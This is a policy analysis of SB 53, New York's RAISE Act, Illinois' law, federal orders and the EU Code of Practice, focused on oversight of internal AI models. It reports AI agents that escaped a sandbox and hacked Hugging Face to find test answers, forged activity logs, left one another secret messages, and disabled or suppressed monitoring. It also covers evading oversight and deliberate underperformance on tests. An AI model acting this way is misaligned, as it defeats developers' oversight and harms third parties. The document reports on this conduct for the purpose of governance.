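Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. There are four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to the weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
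- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to make it do so.

Only the last of these can give a warning before anyone is hurt.

### What the state learns about internal use

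In its safety framework, a large developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers, and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. Under section 22757.12(d), it must also send Cal OES, every three months, a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the agency in writing.

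SB 53 requires a company to summarize "any assessment" that exists, but doesn't clearly require it to make one. The company chooses which models to assess, when, and with which tests. It also decides how much to put in the summary, since the law sets no minimum content. SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to demand the full assessment or to test the model.

The company's own framework can fill part of this gap, because the company has to follow it. Suppose Tern, the invented lab from earlier sections, promises to assess every model before more than 100 employees use it. Tern must then make the assessment and send a summary, or risk a penalty. If it promises an assessment only "where appropriate", it takes on less legal risk, because it could use a model for months, decide that no assessment was appropriate and send nothing.

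SB 53 can arguably be read more strictly. A three-month schedule makes little sense unless the company has something to send each time, and the law requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. The ban on misleading statements also isn't limited to published ones, so it should cover a company's summaries. But a company could satisfy even this reading with a short summary of a superficial assessment.

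In the earlier example, Tern's model did a week of a junior researcher's work in March and went on sale in September. Under SB 53, Cal OES might have received a summary by June, if Tern had assessed the model and thought its research ability was relevant to a catastrophic risk. The public would have learned nothing until September, and nothing at all if Tern had kept the model for itself. Three months is a long wait even for the state, since the whole period between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and its system card could have fallen between two summaries.

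Few people can read the summaries. Companies submit them through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. SB 53 exempts the summaries from California's Public Records Act, and Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. One clause allows the agency to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government, but it doesn't include these summaries. Cal OES must also produce an annual report from January 2027, but the report doesn't have to cover anything except incidents.

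The Legislature justified the secrecy by finding that assessments of internal use may contain information that could threaten public safety. That is a good reason to withhold an account of how a model got past its monitors, but it hardly justifies withholding how many companies sent a summary or whether any rated the risk as high.

Confidential summaries still have some value because they go to Cal OES, which answers to the governor instead of the president. Kokotajlo fears that only the company and the White House will know about an AGI project. But SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body. If the White House joined a secret project and the contract forbade telling the states, California might learn nothing about it.

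### SB 53 and the six demands

SB 53 doesn't fully meet any of the six demands.

| Demand | Result | Clause that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability reports | Absent | 22757.12(c): the public report is due at deployment, and 22757.11(e) leaves internal use out of "deploy" |
| Public safety cases | Partly met | 22757.12(c)(2): summaries of risk assessments for deployed models; 22757.13(f) keeps those on internal use out of public records |
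| Outside access to unreleased models | Absent | 22757.12(a)(5): the company only has to describe its approach to using third parties |
| Published specifications | Absent | 22757.12(c)(1): intended uses and restrictions, but not the goals or principles the model is trained to follow |
| Protection for staff who speak | Partly met | Labor Code 1107(b): special protection only for employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
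| Limit on the internal-public gap | Absent | None; 22757.12(a)(4) only requires a description of how the company reviews safeguards before extensive internal use |

OpenAI voluntarily met the first demand when it announced Astra's hacking abilities before release and, as Fortune reported, said it had paused some internal work on the model. SB 53 did not require either disclosure.

SB 53 only partly meets the second demand, even for released models, because it requires a summary of a company's risk assessment, not a safety case. A company can report which tests it ran and that the risk was low without explaining why the test results support that conclusion. However, SB 53 makes a company's safety framework legally binding, which the four measures Ball and Kokotajlo proposed in 2024 would not have done.

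SB 53 strongly protects the few employees who qualify. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

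But the bill originally covered more people. A July 2025 version protected employees and contractors of large developers, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened the safeguards critics had sought. An engineer whose job is only to make models more capable can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation. That law is much less help for reporting a lawful project that the engineer thinks is dangerous. SB 1047 would have protected such a report.

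Even protected employees may report only to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. This leaves out the public comments that Kokotajlo wants labs to encourage. But if Tern's framework promised a full-length research test and managers cut the time to lower the score, they would break the law, and an employee could report it.

### The first year in force

The first public accusation of a violation came within six weeks. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that was the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The framework called for safeguards against a high-risk model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated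 California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. It admitted that its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of such independence, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

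Whoever was right, the dispute shows that a framework may do little to bind a company that interprets it after the fact. OpenAI explained its reading in the report it published with the model. If it had clarified the framework before release, outsiders could have debated the rule itself before judging whether OpenAI had broken it.

In May, OpenAI published a new document for SB 53, the Frontier Governance Framework. In it, the company promised to assess each new model for four dangers (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign each danger a risk tier from one to three. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them.

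This time, The Midas Project alleged at least three violations. This complaint is stronger than the one in February because anyone can check whether a system card contains the tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53 and pointed to its assessments under the older Preparedness Framework. But that framework has no category for loss of control, so those assessments can't replace the missing one. If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, it may have followed its framework and still failed to publish the required summary. At $1 million per violation, three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

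SB 53 also lets a company weaken or abandon its promises if it publishes the change with a justification. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. Some companies publish more than the law requires. Anthropic's August risk report covered a model that the public can't use, although SB 53 required only a confidential summary of any such assessment.

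### The hack that nobody had to report

In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI had switched off their safety filters to measure how well they could hack. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. OpenAI and Hugging Face had told the public about it themselves.

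Nobody was killed or injured, which rules out two of the four kinds of incident, and the known damage was nowhere near catastrophic, which rules out a third. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. Mission Local reports that METR found the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. KQED reports that SB 53 excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law's text is less clear. It excludes deception in a test designed to produce that deception, whereas OpenAI's test was about hacking.

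OpenAI arguably should therefore have reported the incident, if the agents' behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A spokesperson for Cal OES, which reviews reports, took a narrower view, saying the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told the hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

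Anthropic's testimony at the hearing gives another reason to look inside labs. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber policy at Anthropic, said the safeguards on the company's public models would have blocked the three break-ins it had found in its own tests (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). If she is right, the version staff test can be more dangerous than the one customers use, and the public report on a released model may contain little about the test version.

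On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of the escape for weeks, and that the company admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta accuses the company of answering his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

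In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI said the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has found, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports. Boone also reports that Bonta pointed to OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That sounds much closer to the deception SB 53 describes. Incident reports are exempt from public records law, so outsiders can't easily find out whether OpenAI reported this to the state.

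The public should get somewhat more information in 2027, when Cal OES must start reporting each year on the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. Both annual reports will combine cases and leave out names. If Cal OES keeps to its narrow reading, its report could include no incidents even for a year with many escapes.

### Trusting the companies and verifying what they report

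*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, examines how California should put SB 53 into practice. According to the study, governments may entrench bad policies if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the companies' claims.

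Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step but think more should follow. They say several choices will shape how the law works, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort information about incidents. They conclude that California needs to improve its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

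SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. The law gives Cal OES reports, but no inspectors and no right to test models. Bonta had to use subpoenas to seek details of OpenAI's incidents, and he says he received little. Some of the study's contributors now work for the agency or for companies that report to it. One author has moved to Cal OES and another to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the study, now works at OpenAI.

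Updating the law is also difficult. After the hack, Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions that decide which models and companies the law covers. Its recommendations don't have to cover "critical safety incident", the definition that mattered most in July. Only the Legislature can make the changes. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that a federal law should instead let agencies set standards.

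### What changed in 2026 and what may come next

OpenAI, which had not supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it, asked California in August to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company proposes that developers monitor these models for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose its confidential information. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but not an agent that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring without touching anyone else's systems. However, OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections against models that get around internal security.

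The request came in the last days of the legislative session. Newsom did sign two bills on auditors. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. When AB 1405 was before the Senate, the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 1405* (2025), described it as setting minimum standards for audits carried out under state law. SB 53 requires no such audits, so the two bills help prepare auditors but don't give them a right to inspect frontier labs.

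In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived the idea of a kill switch, as Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported. He also told them to speed up work on the two auditor laws. The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out the main proposals:

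- the state, instead of the companies, would set baseline safety standards;
- companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment;
- companies would report more kinds of incident and have verified ways to shut their models down, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency;
- the state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, and there would be more transparency about automated AI research.

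Compulsory testing during training would address the largest gap in SB 53, because someone outside the company would examine a model before its release. It would also partly meet the demand for outside access. To meet the demand for public safety cases, the law would have to make the auditors' findings public. Sending them only to Cal OES under the present confidentiality rules would give the state much more information but leave the public with little more than it has now.

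The proposals are not yet law, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes over, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

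## New York, Illinois and federal policy

New York and Illinois have passed laws closely based on SB 53, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the three state laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey thinks compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can, and he argues that it holds developers to their safety commitments. The laws mostly do hold developers to those commitments, because a large lab that breaks its own framework risks a penalty in all three states. But the lab can rewrite the framework, and the states differ in what they can find out about models that only the lab's staff use.

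### What New York removed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the legislature's text with one much closer to California's. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

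The legislature's version would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). This ban was the most important provision left out of the final law. Under that law, a company can rate a model's risk as high, publish a summary of that assessment and still release the model, as long as its own framework allows this.

The amendment also changed which companies the law covers. The legislature's version applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final law uses California's revenue test instead, so it too leaves out start-ups that sell nothing. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later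 ones.

The legislature's version addressed "critical harm", which TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. The final law is stricter in one respect, because it lowers the threshold for deaths and serious injuries to more than 50 people.

### The two laws side by side

The table compares the amended New York text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026.

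| | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if they and their affiliates had over $500 million in revenue the year before | The same |
| Published safety framework | From 2027 | From 2028 |
| Public report on a model | Before or at release to third parties | The same |
| Risk from internal use | Confidential summary to the state every three months, or on another agreed schedule | The same |
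| Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same |
| Who supervises | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency, with the attorney general |
| Independent audit | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same |

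Even the higher penalty is only a little more than two days' revenue for a company at the revenue limit.

California gives companies 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Those two states also make it harder to delay the start of that period, which begins once a company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. A company that had the evidence but took weeks to reach a conclusion would therefore be late. But both states copied California's four kinds of incident, so a hack like the one on Hugging Face could lead to the same argument about whether it counts.

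### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor checks whether the company has complied with section 10 of the Act, which covers the framework, the reports on released models, the summaries about internal use and the ban on misleading statements.

The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company pays the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result. It must hand over all materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read them at the company's premises and not take notes or make copies.

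The auditor then reports on whether the company substantially complied, on any material deviations and on its internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The state is also entitled to see only the redacted version, so officials may know no more than the public about what the company removed.

Tern, for example, promises to assess every model before more than 100 employees use it. The auditor could compare the assessment date with records of who used the model. If 300 employees had already been using it for a month, the auditor would have to report that, and the public could learn about it even if Tern never released the model. No other state duty would produce that information. But if Tern had promised an assessment only "where appropriate", the auditor might have nothing to report.

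The main weakness of a compliance audit is that the auditor checks whether Tern kept its promises but has no duty to test the model or judge whether it is safe. In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR addressed the harder question of whether the evidence supported the conclusion. An ambitious Illinois auditor might address it too, using the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a cautious one could check only that the documents exist.

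The audit is also slow. If a company breaks its framework just after an audit ends, the public might not find out for more than a year. The first audits are due in 2028, and Kokotajlo thinks there is a 50% chance that companies will have automated all AI research by the end of that year.

### What the states can learn about internal models

Both laws share two weaknesses with California's. They don't count internal use as deployment, and no clause plainly requires a company to assess the risk from internal use. They differ from California's law mostly in what officials can do next.

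In California, a company can choose its own reasonable schedule for the summaries if it tells the state. In New York and Illinois, the state must agree to the schedule. Without that requirement, a company about to automate its research could switch from quarterly to yearly summaries just when even quarterly ones were becoming too slow.

New York's office may pass the summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. California and Illinois provide for sharing incident reports but not these summaries. The New York clause isn't limited to state bodies, so the office could probably tell a committee of Congress that a lab had rated the risk from an unreleased model as high. Congress could learn this way about a project that a company and the White House were together keeping secret, but an official would have to choose to share the information.

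New York's office can also write rules, and it may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides they would promote safety and transparency. It could use this power to set minimum contents for the summaries, or perhaps to make labs publish a notice when an internal model crosses a threshold. A company would probably object that the office was inventing duties the legislature had left out. The clause's examples are fairly modest, such as information after an incident and copies of frameworks, but the list isn't exhaustive. Neither California nor Illinois gives its agency such a broad power to add disclosures.

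Both states also require a large developer to register before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. The registration statement names the company, its main owners and its contacts. Because the duty begins before release, a lab with a secret model would have to register, but the statement doesn't have to mention the model.

The laws may also not cover some internal models at all. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so it wouldn't cover a model that a company trained elsewhere and kept away from staff and computers in New York. California's law is more important for secret projects, since OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national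 standard, because developers will operate their models in those states and nationwide. That argument is convincing for public models but weaker for internal ones.

Neither New York nor Illinois copied California's exception for conflicts with federal contracts. A company therefore couldn't withhold its summaries solely because a federal contract required confidentiality, though federal secrecy law might still bar it from sending them.

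All three states keep the summaries out of public records. New York's clause seems to contain a drafting mistake, because it exempts internal-use reports made under section 1421, while companies must send the summaries under section 1422. A court would probably still protect the summaries, since the legislature's intention is clear. The public may get some information from the agencies' annual reports, which start in January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois. Both agencies may include any information they consider relevant to model safety, so they could at least publish totals drawn from the summaries.

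### New York, Illinois and the six demands

| Demand | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Capability reports | Absent, though the office might add them by rule | Absent |
| Public safety cases | Partly met: summaries of risk assessments for released models | Partly met: the same summaries, plus a redacted audit report from 2028 |
| Outside access to unreleased models | Absent | Very slightly met: auditors can see documents, but have no express right to test models |
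| Published specifications | Absent | Absent |
| Protection for staff who speak | Absent from the Act, which leaves staff to rely on general employment law | Partly met: special protection for staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Limit on the internal-public gap | Absent | Absent |

Illinois protects the same narrow group of employees as California, and it doesn't protect public comments either.

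Illinois gives the public more information about whether companies keep their promises, while New York gives officials more power to ask for information that the law doesn't yet require, so neither state clearly does better overall. A state that combined the two approaches could set a minimum standard for internal assessments and then have someone check the assessments. New York might move in that direction, since State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who introduced the amendment, has also introduced a bill on third-party verification of compliance.

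### A classified test of hacking ability

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued on 2 June 2026, instead creates a secret federal process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The results determine which models count as "covered frontier models", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".

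The Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, design the arrangements for this access. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order calls for confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, and developers may work with the government to choose the trusted partners. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes the arrangement as an "early look" for the government and stresses that it creates no compulsory licensing or approval.

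Even a company that knows its model is covered might not learn how the model did, because the government will share results with a developer only "as appropriate". The order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities", apparently leaving the definition to the secret process, which Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, expects to work like a classified intelligence function.

A classified assessment informs the government but not the public, the outcome that the 2024 proposal in TIME warned of. Even the anonymous notices that Ball and Kokotajlo would have allowed were meant for the public. Under the order, officials can discover that a model is a major advance in hacking and tell nobody else. The company may publish its own tests, but the order doesn't require it to, and outsiders can't compare its results with the government's.

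Publishing detailed results could help criminals, but the government could still publish a short notice that an unnamed model had reached the threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that few people would object to the cybersecurity measures on their own.

The order also leaves two gaps in what the government learns. The first is internal use. The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, so the government may never examine a model that a company keeps for its own staff. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partners 42 days after internal use began. If the order had been in force, the government's 30 days would have started 12 days after internal use began, at the earliest. That is reasonably prompt, but only because Anthropic was planning to share the model.

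The second gap is that the assessment covers only hacking, so it would not cover a model that could automate most of a lab's research but was mediocre at cyberattacks. The AI 2027 authors worry most about the ability to automate research, and a company would have good commercial reasons not to share a model that had it with anyone.

### Efforts to override state laws

As of late November 2026, no federal statute had overridden the state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts to override them in the past year: an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

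The December 2025 executive order, number 14365, directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and it denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine writes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that the New York and California laws could be prime targets. In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress for a single "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the FTC sought comments on its view that federal rules can implicitly override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act.

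Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, and EPIC says the same of the FTC. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to sue, but they still have to win in court. A lawsuit may still have an effect without a judgment. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and Colorado replaced it in May, before any court had ruled. EPIC complained that the replacement dropped many important safety and testing requirements. Other states have probably noticed, though the suits may not have been the only reason for the change.

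Congress could decide the question with a federal law, and its proposals have become less restrictive of the states. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft also contained federal rules on transparency, incident reports and whistleblowers.

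They introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reports. The official summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) also describes an emergency federal power to restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill covers most of what California, New York and Illinois now require, so its effect on those states would depend largely on whether the word "new" exempts laws already in force. It would probably stop states from requiring capability reports later.

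In November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead. The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect people more. Democrats take control of the House in January, so this version has a better chance there than the earlier ones. It would still have to pass the Senate, and then get either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

A federal floor would be much better for disclosure than a ban on state rules, but someone would have to decide which law was more protective. Suppose a federal law required incident reports within 24 hours and annual audits but did not cover internal use. If a court compared the laws as a whole, it might find the federal one stronger and New York would lose its summaries, whereas a clause-by-clause comparison would let New York keep them.

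Illinois could lose its summaries even if Congress left state law alone. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states let companies meet some state duties by following equivalent federal standards. New York limits this to incident reports. In Illinois, a company that follows an approved federal standard can count as complying with the whole Act. The standard must require equivalent incident reports and audits and address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way, but the conditions don't mention internal use. The state agency could, with good reason, refuse to approve a federal standard that left out internal use.

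## The EU Code of Practice

European law requires far more detail about an AI model than the three American state laws do, but most of that detail goes to a regulator. The European Union's AI Act puts binding duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, and extra duties on those whose models carry "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for the risk that the most capable models will cause widespread harm to health, safety, security, basic rights or society as a whole. Article 55 requires companies with such models to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models, but the article doesn't specify how.

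The Code of Practice details how companies can comply with the AI Act. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, and a company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must prove compliance another way.

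The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is the one that matters for frontier labs, and it sets out ten commitments. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A company can contest this by arguing that its model is well behind the frontier. The Act has no revenue test, so a start-up with huge investment and few customers would have the full duties once it offered such a model in Europe, although small companies may file less detailed reports.

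### Who signed and when enforcement began

The Commission lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. PPC Land reported that Meta refused to sign. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, aren't on the list either.

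The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, postponed some of the Act's other duties in 2026, but it did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

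The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A 3% fine is about eleven days' revenue, compared with less than a day's for one violation in California.

### From the framework to the decision to proceed

A signatory first writes a safety framework, which must take into account the models it is "developing, making available on the market, and/or using". For each main risk, the company sets capability thresholds, which the Code calls tiers, and describes the safeguards it would need at each one. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached.

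The company must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has reached, and explain its assumptions. No American state requires such a forecast. Within five business days of approving its framework, the company must send an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The last includes dangers from AI systems that create or improve other AI systems on their own, so it covers automated research more directly than California's SB 53 does. Signatories must also consider a longer list of possible risks, which includes "concentration of power". That is close to Kokotajlo's worry about executives with an obedient AGI, but a company may decide that its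 model doesn't pose this risk.

For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Its testers must give the model tools like those users will have, and must try to stop it from deliberately underperforming. These rules would make it hard for Tern, the invented lab from earlier sections, to lower an unwelcome test score by giving its model less time.

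A signatory must run lighter tests during development, at points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of training or when it widens access. The full assessment is due "at least before placing the model on the market". Tern could therefore use a model internally for months after running only automated tests.

Finally, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable, using its own criteria and a safety margin. It may continue to develop the model, offer it for sale or use it only if they are. The Code defines "use" to include the company's own use, so a signatory that found the risk of a covered model unacceptable would have to deal with the risk before its staff could continue using the model. The main limit of this requirement is that the company itself makes the first judgement about whether the risks are acceptable.

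### The model report

A signatory must write a model report for the AI Office before putting a model on the EU market. The report must contain "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". The signatory must also say what foreseeable changes would make the justification fail, and how it decided to go ahead.

Of the documents the law requires, this report comes closest to a safety case. Tern's argument that its model couldn't escape assumed, among other things, that staff would keep using the model with the same tools. Under the Code, Tern would list that assumption and update the report if it gave the model new tools.

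The company must also give the AI Office all test results that help to explain the risks, a description of how it ran the tests, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Because the samples are random, the company can't choose flattering ones. The AI Office can ask for more.

Some of the contents go beyond a safety case. The company must supply its model specification and system prompt, and describe how it has used the model to develop, oversee or test other models. It must also outline its plans for the next six months and how more advanced models may differ from its current ones. It should tell the AI Office if it has found a much more efficient design, or if the model's reasoning has become harder for humans to read. Kokotajlo's 2025 proposals would have let labs keep some of this secret from everyone.

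Companies must submit the report "by the time they place a model on the market". The AI Office may accept a delay of up to 15 business days if it believes that the company is acting in good faith, but the company must still hand over an interim report with its justification immediately. A post on the AI Futures blog gives companies three weeks after release, but that applies only under this exception. Later, the company must update the report whenever something seriously undermines the justification, and normally every six months for its most capable models on the market.

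### What may reach the public

Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary of a model report must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms. A company does not have to publish this summary for a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, one it has already assessed.

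The Code doesn't specify who decides what is necessary. In practice the company decides first, and the AI Office can object. Publication is arguably almost always necessary for frontier models, because the science is immature and outside readers find mistakes that companies miss. But a company could reply that the AI Office and the outside evaluators have already assessed the risks, and the Code's wording partly supports this.

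The condition matters more for developers that the state laws don't cover than for the big American labs, which California already requires to publish summaries of their risk assessments.

### Outside evaluators and serious incidents

Both the company's own staff and qualified independent evaluators must test a model before it goes on the market. A company can skip the independent tests if the model is about as safe as an earlier one. It can also go ahead without them if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

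After release, the company must give "an adequate number" of evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to that model's reasoning where available, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators and may not train on their tests without permission. It also can't normally delay their findings for more than 30 business days. These rules address several of the problems evaluators have had with voluntary access. But they apply only once a model is on the market, and "an adequate number" could mean very few evaluators or very many.

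Signatories must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, with deadlines that depend on the harm:

| What the model helped to cause | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

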